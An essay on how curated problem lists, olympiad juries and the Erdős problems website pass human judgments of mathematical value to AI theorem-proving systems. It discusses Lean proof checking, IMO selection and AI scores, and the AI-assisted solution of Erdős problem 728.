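# Curated problem lists and competitions as a source of human judgments of mathematical value

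## Correct mathematics and valuable mathematics

Mathematicians have long kept lists of problems they would like to see solved. Juries set problems for student olympiads, Paul Erdős posed open questions for most of his life and other people collected them, and institutes have offered prize money for solutions. AI systems that prove theorems have so far worked mostly on problems from such lists. The people who made the lists had already decided which theorems were worth proving, so the systems only had to prove them.

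Arithmetic shows why somebody has to decide which correct mathematics is valuable. The equation 317 × 291 = 92,247 is true, and a proof checker, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, will accept a proof of it instantly. The same is true for any other pair of three-digit numbers. There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 such pairs, which give about 810,000 theorems that nobody wants, although they are as certain as anything in mathematics.

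An elaborate statement can be as trivial as a simple one. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, wrote a short script that produced and verified an identity featuring the Gamma function, the golden ratio, the Riemann zeta function and Euler's identity. Each of the ornate factors on the left equals 1, the infinite series on the right sums to the logarithm of 2, and the identity reduces to 1 + 1 = 2. They quote Henri Poincaré, who thought that anyone could make new combinations of known mathematical objects but nearly all would be devoid of interest, so discovery consists in selection. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, likewise starts from the point that mathematics does not aim to record everything true, since a machine could enumerate that.

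A widely used checker is the kernel of Lean, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a programming language, with its software, for writing definitions, statements and proofs. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel is minimal and only checks finished proofs. Automation that searches for proofs sits outside the kernel and must supply a complete proof for checking, so a bug in the search does not let a false theorem through. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel is kept small to make the whole system easier to trust. An optional extension lets the kernel calculate with whole numbers directly, so it can compute 317 × 291 very quickly.

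The kernel cannot work from an ordinary sentence of mathematics, so someone first has to write the problem in Lean's language. The result is a formal statement, a version of the problem precise enough for a program to check a claimed proof of it.

A statement is correct if it follows from the axioms by valid steps. Mathematical value is whatever makes a result worth having beyond correctness, such as depth, usefulness to other results, or the understanding it gives. Mathematicians have not agreed on a tighter definition. Terence Tao's essay *What is good mathematics?* lists twelve things the phrase could refer to, including problem-solving, technique, theory, insight, exposition and taste, and finds no general agreement on how to weigh them. This lack of agreement did little harm for a long time. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, reported in Understanding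 AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Tao observed that mathematicians' various goals used to be aligned. Solving a hard problem also helped people understand the subject and brought together those who worked on it.

A curated list is a set of problems that people selected, whether or not they stated their reasons. The person who first posed a problem is often not the curator, who decides whether to list it and how to word it. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, but they range in age from the Riemann hypothesis of 1859 to the P versus NP problem of 1971. The curators were the four members of the institute's founding scientific board, Alain Connes, Arthur Jaffe, Andrew Wiles and Edward Witten, who consulted other leading mathematicians, according to the institute's *The Prize Problems*.

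### How solving listed problems can produce value

With these terms the central claim can be set out as an argument:

1. A proof checker establishes only whether a proof is valid.
2. People put problems on lists for reasons.
3. A system rewarded for solving listed problems directs its effort where those people pointed.
4. So its results can be valuable, although its objective (the quantity its designers built it to increase) never mentions value.

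A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. The Lean manual tells users to separate the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. In its strictest procedure, meant for high-risk cases such as competitions with large rewards or proofs from an unaligned AI, a person writes the statement in a trusted environment. A separate tool then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, using Lean's kernel, an independently written checker, or both. If the person made a mistake in the statement, even this procedure may accept a valid proof of a different claim from the one intended.

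Philosophers also disagree about how much of a proof's worth lies in its being checkable. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that being translatable into a formal system is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value, by which they mean fitness for the roles that proofs play in mathematical practice. They are arguing against what philosophers call the Standard View, which holds that an ordinary published proof owes its value to the formal proof that someone could in principle construct from it.

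Most of this dispute does not affect the argument, which requires only that correctness is not sufficient for mathematical value. Weatherall and Wolfson expect many defenders of the Standard View to grant that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. The more contentious claim is that correctness is not necessary either, because some flawed proofs have been exceptionally valuable. If that is right, a reward that depends on a checker misses some valuable proofs because they are flawed.

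Li and colleagues prove that, in one idealized setting, a system cannot use the checker's verdicts as clues to what is valuable. In their model, the checker accepts a large set of statements, and a smaller set of valuable ones is hidden inside it. The system sees examples from the valuable set one after another (these stand for the published literature) and has to work out the rest. It can eventually produce all the remaining valuable statements, and only those, in exactly the same cases with the checker as without it. A system that aims to miss nothing valuable will make errors either way, but with the checker its errors are trivial truths instead of false claims. The model treats value as a sharp yes-or-no property, fixed in advance, and real mathematical value is surely messier than that. The reasoning still carries over well enough. The checker gives the same verdict on every statement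 it accepts, so any information about which ones matter has to come from somewhere else.

### What a listing expresses

On a curated list, that information comes from the people who chose the problems, and their reasons vary a good deal. Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics whom the Clay Mathematics Institute quotes, writes that people may want the missing knowledge for practical use, entirely for its own sake, or because the gap points to a weakness in existing theory. The reasons can also be social. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) discusses interviews in which Morten Misfeldt and Mikkel Willum Johansen asked research mathematicians how they choose problems. The mathematicians wanted to find a problem interesting themselves and to have some assurance that their colleagues would too. If curators think the same way, their choices are partly guesses about what their audience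 will find interesting.

The classic account of what makes a problem good is David Hilbert's lecture to the 1900 International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris. The American Mathematical Society reprinted the English text as Hilbert (2000), *Mathematical Problems*. Hilbert warns that judging a problem's value in advance is difficult and often impossible, because the value depends on what science eventually gains from the problem, but he still offers general criteria. A good problem should be clear. He cites an old saying that a theory is complete only when you can explain it to the first man you meet on the street, and he demands this even more of a problem. A good problem should also be difficult enough to entice us, but not completely inaccessible. It should be a guide post "on the mazy paths to hidden truths" and, in the end, a reminder of the pleasure of having solved it.

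Hilbert later requires that a solution's correctness can be established in a finite number of steps from a finite number of exactly formulated hypotheses. A proof checker enforces roughly this requirement, but it does not apply the separate criteria for problems.

Hilbert's criterion of clarity concerns the wording of a problem. His other criteria correspond fairly closely to four judgments that people may express by listing a problem: that it is important, hard, possible for someone to solve, and pleasing. The Clay institute's account of its list covers only some of these judgments.

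| Judgment | Hilbert on a good problem | Clay Mathematics Institute on its seven problems |
|---|---|---|
| Important | A guide post to hidden truths | "Important classic problems" |
| Hard | Difficult enough to entice | They "have resisted solution" |
| Solvable | Not completely inaccessible | No claim, and no time limit on the prizes |
| Pleasing | A reminder of the pleasure of solving it | Not among the stated aims |

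These judgments can differ for a single problem, such as the 3x + 1 problem. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. In *The 3x+1 Problem* (2021), Jeffrey Lagarias judges the problem by Hilbert's criteria and finds it clear, difficult and close to "perfect". He also calls it dangerous, because people can work hard on it and get nowhere, and he accepts that it may remain out of human reach. Someone who puts this problem on a list is saying that it is difficult and probably that it is appealing, but can hardly promise that anyone will solve it.

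Judgments of solvability can go wrong in stranger ways. Hilbert was convinced that every definite mathematical problem can be settled exactly, either by an answer or by a proof that the solution sought is impossible. The first problem on his own list was Cantor's continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets of real numbers. As Li and colleagues note, ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, does not decide it. Whether that counts as a settlement depends on how broadly one interprets Hilbert's claim.

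Some problems are listed for reasons that have little to do with their answers. Hilbert recalls that Johann Bernoulli publicly posed the problem of the line of quickest descent so that other mathematicians could test their methods and measure their strength. A problem with that purpose has to be hard in the right way, but it may not matter much whether anyone needs the result. In this case the result did matter, since Hilbert credits the problem and others like it with giving rise to the calculus of variations. Accidents also affect which problems are presented. Hilbert's published text has 23 problems, but according to the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness, he described only ten in the lecture for lack of time.

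The list of Millennium problems serves several purposes. The Clay Mathematics Institute says that, unlike Hilbert, it did not set out to define new challenges. It wanted to record some of the most difficult problems that mathematicians were struggling with at the turn of the millennium, recognize achievements of historical dimension, and show the public that mathematics still abounds in important unsolved problems. The Institute's *Principal Activities* combines difficulty and importance in the phrase "hard, significant problems", and an outsider cannot tell from the list how much each contributed to a problem's inclusion. The prize money doesn't show this either, because *The Millennium Prize Problems* lists the same $1 million for each problem. Erdős offered different sums for some of his problems, which at least ranked them.

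### What reaches a system that only solves

People also direct their effort toward the problems they are given. Hilbert thought that anyone who looks for methods without a definite problem in mind mostly looks in vain. The mechanism is cruder with an AI system, because developers may train it by reinforcing whatever led to an accepted proof, or simply run it on the list and count the successes. Either way, the effort goes into the listed questions. But a problem's formal statement leaves out the reasons for asking it, so a system can satisfy the statement without serving its purpose.

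The Clay Mathematics Institute anticipated this difficulty with human solvers. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a text dated September 2018, requires a solution to answer the questions in the official description, so a paper that addresses only closely related questions does not qualify. For P versus NP and the Navier–Stokes problem, a resolution in either direction goes through the standard evaluation. For the other five problems, the institute may award the prize for a counterexample that effectively resolves the problem. If the counterexample only exposes a special case and the original problem survives with rewording, the finder may get a small award from other funds.

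The rules leave further decisions to people. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and the mathematical community must generally accept it before a committee with at least two experts in the area examines it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced his prize in 2010, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. A reward that depends only on a proof checker has none of these safeguards. The reward is the same for a counterexample to a badly worded special case as for a resolution of the real problem, provided both prove the formal statement.

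A system may also get most of its reward from the least important problems on a list. If every solved problem counts the same, most of the reward comes from the easiest problems, and curators seldom claim that these are also the most important.

The argument supports only the conclusion that results *can* be valuable. Hilbert's own examples show how unpredictable the gain is. Fermat had asserted that, for exponents above 2, xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in whole numbers apart from self-evident ones. Hilbert calls this a very special and "apparently unimportant" problem, yet it led Ernst Kummer to introduce ideal numbers. The theory that grew from them was central to number theory by 1900, when Fermat's assertion was still unproved. The three-body problem, about the motion of three bodies under gravity, led Poincaré to fruitful methods for celestial mechanics, though he had only come nearer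 to a solution. In both cases the value lay in what people developed while trying to solve the problem, and a reward given only for a finished solution would not have measured it.

When a system's results have value because a person chose the problem, that value is inherited. The alternative is specified value, which designers write into the system's objective as a rule, a formula or a learned score. They might reward theorems with a short statement and a long proof, or train a model to predict which theorems mathematicians will single out.

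One way to distinguish inherited value from specified value is to imagine replacing the curated list with the 810,000 products of three-digit numbers and changing nothing else. A system whose results had only inherited value would still be rewarded for each accepted proof, but its output would be worthless. A system with specified value would score badly on the products, assuming a decent specification, and if it could choose its own statements, the reward would favor different ones. In one mixed case, a curator rates each problem for importance and the reward depends on the ratings, so the objective includes value, but only for the problems the curator rated.

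To specify mathematical value with a written rule or a trained score, people need some account of what makes mathematics good, or at least a large stock of examples. They also have to decide how to weight its different qualities, on which Tao found no agreement. A curator can pick out a promising problem without doing any of this, while admitting, as Hilbert did, that its value is hard to judge in advance.

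## What competition problems are chosen for

The curators of a student olympiad have a narrower job than Hilbert did. They need a handful of problems that will separate several hundred strong teenagers by ability over two days, and nobody expects them to predict what science will gain from the answers. The best-known student olympiad is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which began in Romania in 1959 and now draws teams of up to six students from more than 100 countries. AI developers have tested their systems on its problems for years, so they have been working toward a standard that juries set for schoolchildren.

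### How an olympiad paper comes together

An IMO paper has six problems, each worth seven points. Students get three problems on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours per day. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, a problem reaches the paper in these steps:

1. Each participating country except the host proposes up to six problems, with solutions. For the 2026 contest in Shanghai, the deadline was April 17.
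2. A Problem Selection Committee, which the host appoints, picks a shortlist from the proposals.
3. The shortlist goes to the jury, which consists of the leaders of the national teams and a chair. In 2026 the leaders got it on July 10, five days before the first exam. Leaders must tell the jury if they or their team already know one of the problems.
4. The jury chooses the six contest problems. Each member has one vote, a simple majority decides, and the chair breaks ties.
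5. The jury approves the wording in the official languages, the translations and the marking schemes.

According to Art of Problem Solving's wiki page *International Mathematical Olympiad*, the competition often receives more than 100 proposed problems and shortlists only 26 to 32.

The regulations set only a few criteria for proposals. A problem should be new, meaning that nobody has used it in or suggested it for another competition. A country's proposals should vary in difficulty and, as far as possible, cover various fields of pre-university mathematics. The IMO Foundation adds that contestants do not need calculus. The encyclopedia article *International Mathematical Olympiad* traces this limit to a principle that the questions should make sense to anyone who knows basic mathematics, even if solving them takes much more. Supporters think this principle encourages proposers to look for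 elegant, deceptively simple problems. The principle is close to Hilbert's demand that a good problem be clear enough to explain to a passer-by.

The jury also arranges the problems by difficulty. According to the IMO, the planned order from easiest to hardest is 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so each day starts with an accessible problem and ends with a very hard one. The format implies that a solution has to fit into the exam, though the regulations don't state this. Students would all get about the same score on a problem that none of them could solve and write up in a few hours.

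The six problems come from algebra, combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging finite collections), geometry and number theory. The regulations set no quota for any subject, and their request for variety applies only to the proposals. The final balance depends on the committee's shortlist and the jury's votes. The olympiad organizer who writes as vEnhance also recommends a spread of subjects and difficulties in his advice on choosing problems for the USEMO, an American contest. He warns that a shortage of, say, easy geometry causes trouble later, and admits that the early cuts are "pretty random" because one person cannot try every submission. If IMO committees work under similar pressure, we can infer little about a problem's quality from its absence from the exam.

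### A problem worked through

The last problem of the 1988 IMO is a famous example of what juries like. Contestants had to prove that if *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers and *ab* + 1 divides *a*² + *b*², then the quotient is a perfect square. For example, when *a* = 30 and *b* = 8, the quotient is 964 / 241 = 4, which is 2².

The usual proof assumes that the claim is false and derives a contradiction:

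1. Call the quotient *k* and suppose that it is not a perfect square. Among all pairs of positive whole numbers with this quotient, take one with the smallest sum, and let *a* be at least as large as *b*.
2. Rewrite the condition as *a*² − *kba* + (*b*² − *k*) = 0. If we hold *b* fixed, *a* is one solution of the quadratic equation *x*² − *kbx* + (*b*² − *k*) = 0. The two solutions add up to *kb*, so the other solution, *c* = *kb* − *a*, is also a whole number.
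3. Since *c* solves the same equation, *c*² + *b*² = *k*(*cb* + 1). The left side is positive, so *cb* + 1 is positive and *c* cannot be negative. It cannot be 0 either, because then *k* would equal *b*², a perfect square.
4. So *c* and *b* are another pair of positive whole numbers with quotient *k*. The two solutions multiply to *b*² − *k*, so *c* = (*b*² − *k*)/*a*. That is less than *b*²/*a*, which is at most *b*, which is at most *a*. The new pair therefore has a smaller sum than the smallest one, which is impossible.

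Applying the same step to the example shows where the square comes from. The pair (30, 8) leads to (8, 2), because 4 × 8 − 30 = 2, and (8, 2) leads to (2, 0), because 4 × 2 − 8 = 0. The quotient is 4 for all three pairs, and for (2, 0) it is obviously 2².

The statement fits on two lines and uses only school algebra. Its wording gives no hint that you should treat *a* as an unknown and look for the other solution, but once you do, the proof is nearly finished. These qualities make it an excellent exam question, but they don't make the result important, and the regulations don't require proposers to say what else would follow from their answers. The problem also gives contestants the fact that the quotient is always a square. Somebody had to notice this before anyone could ask students to prove it, and in research that observation might have been the harder part.

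"Short" here means short for a human reader. Problem 2 of the 2026 IMO is to prove that two distances in a figure built around a triangle are equal. *MechGeo* (2026) presents a system for translating geometry problems into Lean and proving them. In that paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took about 80 minutes to produce a 569-line proof of Problem 2. The translation loosened the jury's condition that certain points lie strictly inside certain triangles, but this was harmless here because it made the Lean theorem slightly stronger than the original problem.

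### From silver to perfect scores

At the 2024 IMO, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, and took two to three days. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language.

A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Deep Think, a language model that writes its proofs in ordinary language, scored 35 points within the time limit. IMO coordinators graded its work by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, but according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), former IMO medalists graded its work, not the IMO. Both models solved five problems, exactly enough for gold. Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* (2025) makes a similar claim for the company's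 system.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced that their AI models had earned perfect scores of 42 at the IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems after the students had finished, that it allowed no human intervention, and that IMO organizers graded the solutions. The same article reports that Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other models and that each scored 42. *Premieră mondială* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, adds that AI agents based on Claude graded Das's test and that only the two Chinese results went through the IMO's official process.

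| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Not the IMO, whose certification of AI results began in 2025 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | Former IMO medalists |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra system (NVIDIA) | 30 | Official IMO graders |
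| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) and dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 each | The IMO, by the companies' account |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | AI agents, in an investor's test |

The NVIDIA result is the least impressive of the 2026 scores but the best documented. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how three versions of one language model proposed, criticized and revised proofs without a proof checker or internet access. The system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, Problems 3 and 6, which put it one point above the gold cutoff of 29.

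Their report also gives a reason to discount scores from AI graders. During the contest, the system's own verifier gave it roughly 32 points, and a separate jury of AI models gave about the same total. Official graders gave it 30, a small difference, but one that would matter for a claim of a perfect score. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of AI graders credited proofs that the human graders mostly rejected.

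According to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026), Xiaohongshu earned its score with a special branch of the model, not the publicly released version, inside custom software that repeatedly generated and improved proofs.

Even with these caveats, the contest probably no longer separates the strongest systems. In the unofficial runs of the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems with two different sets of supporting software. Other AI models audited the proofs, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits. Weaker models still failed on Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs. The jury's planned order puts that problem among the two hardest.

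The problems that the jury considers hard thus seem, to some extent, to be hard for machines too. NVIDIA's system also failed on the two problems that the order marks as hardest, and the 2025 gold-level models missed only Problem 6. But the 2024 systems didn't fit this pattern, since they solved Problem 6 and missed Problems 3 and 5.

### Contest problems as training material

Developers also train AI systems on contest problems. Moshkov and colleagues started with 15,879 hard proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, whose forums hold a large public collection of contest questions. They used another AI model to attempt the problems, repair its failed attempts and judge the results. They then trained one version of their own model on the resulting examples.

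For another version they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that a grader approves. They first let the model try each candidate problem four times and kept the 9,597 that it solved one, two or three times. The filter makes sense, because a model learns little from problems it always solves and gets no successes to reinforce from problems it never solves. But it also limited the selection to problems that the model could already solve at least occasionally, according to the AI judge.

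AlphaProof needed far more formal statements than people had written, so its developers used a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, which produced millions of statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. For the hardest contest problems, it also trained on machine-generated variants of the problem it was trying to solve.

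A system trained this way learns from less human judgment than the origin of its problems might suggest. A bad translation can turn a chosen problem into a trivial or false statement that nobody chose, and proving or disproving that statement still counts as a success. The variants partly reflect the jury's choice, since they resemble a problem that the jury picked, but nobody judged the variants themselves.

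The regulations also require every proposed problem to come with a solution, so contestants know from the start that one exists, that it uses school-level mathematics, and that a good student can find it in a few hours. If an approach to the 1988 problem leads to ten pages of algebra, a contestant can be fairly sure that they've missed something and should start again. A research mathematician can't safely reason this way, because nobody may know whether a research problem has a solution.

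A solver trained mostly on such problems may inherit a preference for problems with short solutions, or at least habits that suit them. It gets much more practice at finding a hidden idea than at working for months on a question that may not have an answer. NVIDIA's filter strengthens this tendency by removing the problems its model never solved. The company's system also submits the shorter of two finished proofs when their average scores are tied.

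This is an inference from the training data, and there is little direct evidence for it. NVIDIA kept its search running after the contest deadline. After more than eight hours, the search found a better solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave that solution four points out of seven, without the official marking scheme. The result on Problem 3 did not improve. These outcomes are consistent with a system suited to short solutions, but equally consistent with the two problems simply being hard. A better test would give a trained solver a mixture of problems, some without short solutions, and record where it spent its effort.

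General training may also weaken the effect, because contest problems may be only a small part of what a generally trained model learns from. Simon Willison quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the company's 2025 model was not specific to the IMO and used general-purpose techniques.

### Do juries judge value?

One could object that all this has little to do with mathematical value, because olympiad juries judge difficulty and elegance instead. The IMO's regulations list its aims as discovering, encouraging and challenging gifted young people, fostering friendships among mathematicians, exchanging information about school syllabuses, and promoting mathematics generally. Obtaining new results is not among them. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the equivalent contest for programming, is more explicit about its selection criteria. Its *ISC procedures and policies*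 has the committee grade proposals for difficulty, novelty of the task and novelty of the solution, and treats a low score for solution novelty as a strong reason to reject a task. A committee could apply these criteria conscientiously without considering whether anyone needs the answer.

The objection is right about usefulness to other results, but it is less convincing about understanding, which is also part of mathematical value. In the 1988 problem, the steps from (30, 8) to (8, 2) to (2, 0) show why the quotient is a square. Confirming the claim for millions of pairs by computer would have revealed almost nothing about the reason. A jury that prefers a problem with a revealing solution is rewarding a quality that mathematicians also want in research.

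This preference affects the choice of problems more than the scores. The IMO grades solutions on correctness, completeness and clarity, so a revealing proof and a laborious one can both get seven points. The regulations allow special prizes for solutions the jury considers outstanding, but these do not count toward the score out of 42 that AI companies announce. A system that learns only from such scores would pick up some of the jury's taste in problems, but it would not be directly rewarded for sharing the jury's taste in proofs. Researchers have separately tested whether AI models agree with people about which contest problems are interesting, by comparing their ratings.

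Contests and research can also share techniques. The trick of moving from one solution of a quadratic to the other is much older than the 1988 contest. The Russian mathematician Andrey Markov used it around 1880 on the equation *x*² + *y*² + *z*² = 3*xyz*, whose solutions turn up in the study of how closely fractions can approximate irrational numbers. Because the technique was used in research first, the example doesn't show that training on contests makes anyone better at research.

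Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal as a boy, tells students in his online essay *Advice on mathematics competitions* not to expect research problems to be as neat and cut-and-dried as olympiad problems. He says olympiad training may help someone finish individual steps quickly, but most of the work is slower and consists of reading the literature, applying known techniques, trying special cases and looking for counterexamples.

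The same question sometimes appears on both kinds of list. In January 2026, AI systems produced proofs for several open problems that Erdős had posed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* recounts that one of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for its IMO team. The test's setters needed to identify the strongest students, while the question was on a list for researchers because Erdős had posed it.

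## The Erdős problems: who chose them and what AI solved

Erdős problems such as Problem 397 reach AI systems through decisions that several people made separately, often decades apart, whereas a jury chooses IMO problems through one process with written rules. Erdős posed each problem, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, put it on his website, erdosproblems.com, and settled its wording. For some problems, volunteers then wrote a formal statement in Lean. Finally, somebody at a company or at home picked the problem and ran a model on it. Any of these people could add a judgment about what was worth solving, or lose one that somebody had made earlier.

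### What Erdős chose

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he posed thousands of questions in his papers and in letters to other mathematicians. UC San Diego's *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, a separate collection of his questions about networks, paraphrases his view that a well-chosen problem can isolate an essential difficulty in an area and serve as a benchmark for progress there. This is close to Hilbert's idea of a problem as a guide post, but Erdős can hardly have held thousands of questions to that standard.

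Where Erdős published a question is a poor guide to how much he cared about it. Problem 1 on Bloom's list concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is one example, because its 16 possible selections have 16 different totals. The question is how small the largest number in such a set of a given size can be. According to Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem", and it dates from 1931, when he was 18. Yet a 2024 copy of the Erdős Problems website records that he and Joel Spencer put it in "The kitchen sink", the last chapter of a book.

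Prizes are a better clue to how much Erdős valued a problem. He often promised his own money to the first person to solve one. The reward could be a token $10 or $25, or thousands of dollars for a problem he considered important or difficult. Since his death, a nonprofit foundation in Iowa has promised to keep paying the prizes.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe Erdős's prize amounts as reflecting his view of a problem's "importance and/or difficulty", and nobody can tell from a single dollar figure how much each contributed. A hard problem could earn a large prize even if little else in mathematics depended on it. The amounts also reflect what Erdős believed when he set them, and he could misjudge how hard a problem was. When Bloom picked 68 open problems for a benchmark in 2026, he included many with large prizes and many with none, and he left out some with large prizes.

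### What Bloom added

Bloom started collecting the problems in early 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. He launched the site with a couple of hundred problems. He hoped that modern techniques would solve many of the more obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult problems.

Bloom chose problems more for their connection to Erdős than for their importance. According to a copy of Bloom's FAQ, the site covers problems that Erdős posed alone or with others. Bloom also includes some questions by other people that Erdős liked and popularized. He expected many entries to be minor, and he listed them partly so that somebody would solve them and get them out of the way.

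Bloom's judgment shows mostly in the wording. When Erdős stated a problem ambiguously, or differently in different papers, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. Each problem has its own page with a status, references and a discussion thread. Readers can mark a problem as looking difficult or tractable, but the copy of the page from Bloom's site has no mark for importance.

The list has grown while people and AI systems have worked through it. On October 31, 2025, it had 1,105 problems, 685 of them open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). By about the start of September 2026, it had 1,217, with 652 open and 565 solved, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* and Quanta report. The number of solved problems thus rose by 145 in roughly ten months. Besides AI discoveries, that increase includes human proofs, newly listed problems that already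 had solutions, and old solutions that had gone unnoticed.

Old solutions turn up often because "open" has a weak meaning on the site. According to the GPT-5 report, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Erdős's questions and their answers were scattered over a huge number of papers. In the same report, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site didn't list as solved. They add that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems whose answers were already known.

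AI developers had practical reasons to use the list anyway. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős problems range from easy to extremely hard, and most belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, says the laboratories realized a single public collection could serve as a benchmark. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys open problems that people claim to have resolved with AI and finds substantial overlap with Bloom's list.

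### One problem from question to proof

Problem 728 is a good one to follow through these steps. It concerns factorials, where *n*! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The question is whether there are whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* that meet three conditions:

- *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!.
- *a* and *b* are both larger than some small fixed fraction of *n*.
- The excess, *a* + *b* − *n*, lies between two chosen multiples of log *n*.

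The logarithm grows very slowly. When *n* is a million, log *n* is only about 14, so the excess has to be tiny compared with *a* and *b*.

For a while, the website's version didn't require the excess to be that small. Without this upper limit, the problem is trivial. If *a* equals *n*, the excess equals *b* and both products are *n*! × *b*!, so one divides the other. If *b* is also about half of *n*, it exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n* once *n* is large enough. The upper limit rules out this solution, because *b* can't be both a fixed fraction of *n* and about as small as log *n* when *n* is large.

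The formal statement has both limits. It belongs to Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection maintained by Google DeepMind with contributions from volunteers. According to a note in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the website displayed a simpler, trivial version, so whoever formalized the problem had noticed that something was missing. To catch errors more systematically, contributors also add easy special cases and known variants, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026). If somebody disproves one of those, a definition is probably wrong.

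Formalization also filters the list for reasons that have little to do with value. Contributors can state a problem in Lean only if its concepts are in Lean's mathematics library or are short enough to define on the spot. They also choose which problems to formalize.

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics at college before dropping out, chose problems by trial. In December 2025 they began giving OpenAI's models batches of Erdős problems to see which ones the models could solve. GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made the problems sound easier. By January 4, 2026, they had a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto had Harmonic's Aristotle check the argument in Lean. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then had ChatGPT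 turn the formal proof into a readable paper, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026).

According to The Decoder, Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback and that the solution was faithful to the original question, but he warned people not to read too much into it. Modified versions of the argument also solved problems 729 and 401, and the number theorist Carl Pomerance extended his own earlier work to reach similar results. But Barreto stresses that the proofs of all three problems closely follow arguments people had already published, and they appear to draw on Pomerance's work.

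No one after Erdős is reported to have picked problem 728 because its answer mattered. Bloom wanted to collect the problems, the volunteers needed an exact statement, and Barreto and Price were looking for something a model could solve. Any judgment that the problem was important therefore came from Erdős alone, and he may not have thought about it for long.

### What happened when laboratories tried everything

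Announced successes are hard to interpret if you don't know how many problems a system attempted. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao complained in his 2026 Congress lecture that people announce successes but not failures. Two teams at Google DeepMind avoided this problem by running their systems on large parts of Bloom's list and publishing the totals.

In the earlier attempt, from December 2 to 9, 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave all 700 problems then marked as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia writes answers in ordinary language, and a built-in component checks them, also in ordinary language. Human mathematicians then graded the answers that passed.

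| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that its checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as definitely right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, including partial ones | 4 |

Only 13 of Aletheia's 63 correct proofs answered the question Erdős meant to ask. In many of the other 50 cases, the team had not told Aletheia how Bloom's site defines certain technical terms, so it chose another legitimate meaning. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had left something out, which made the problem too easy.

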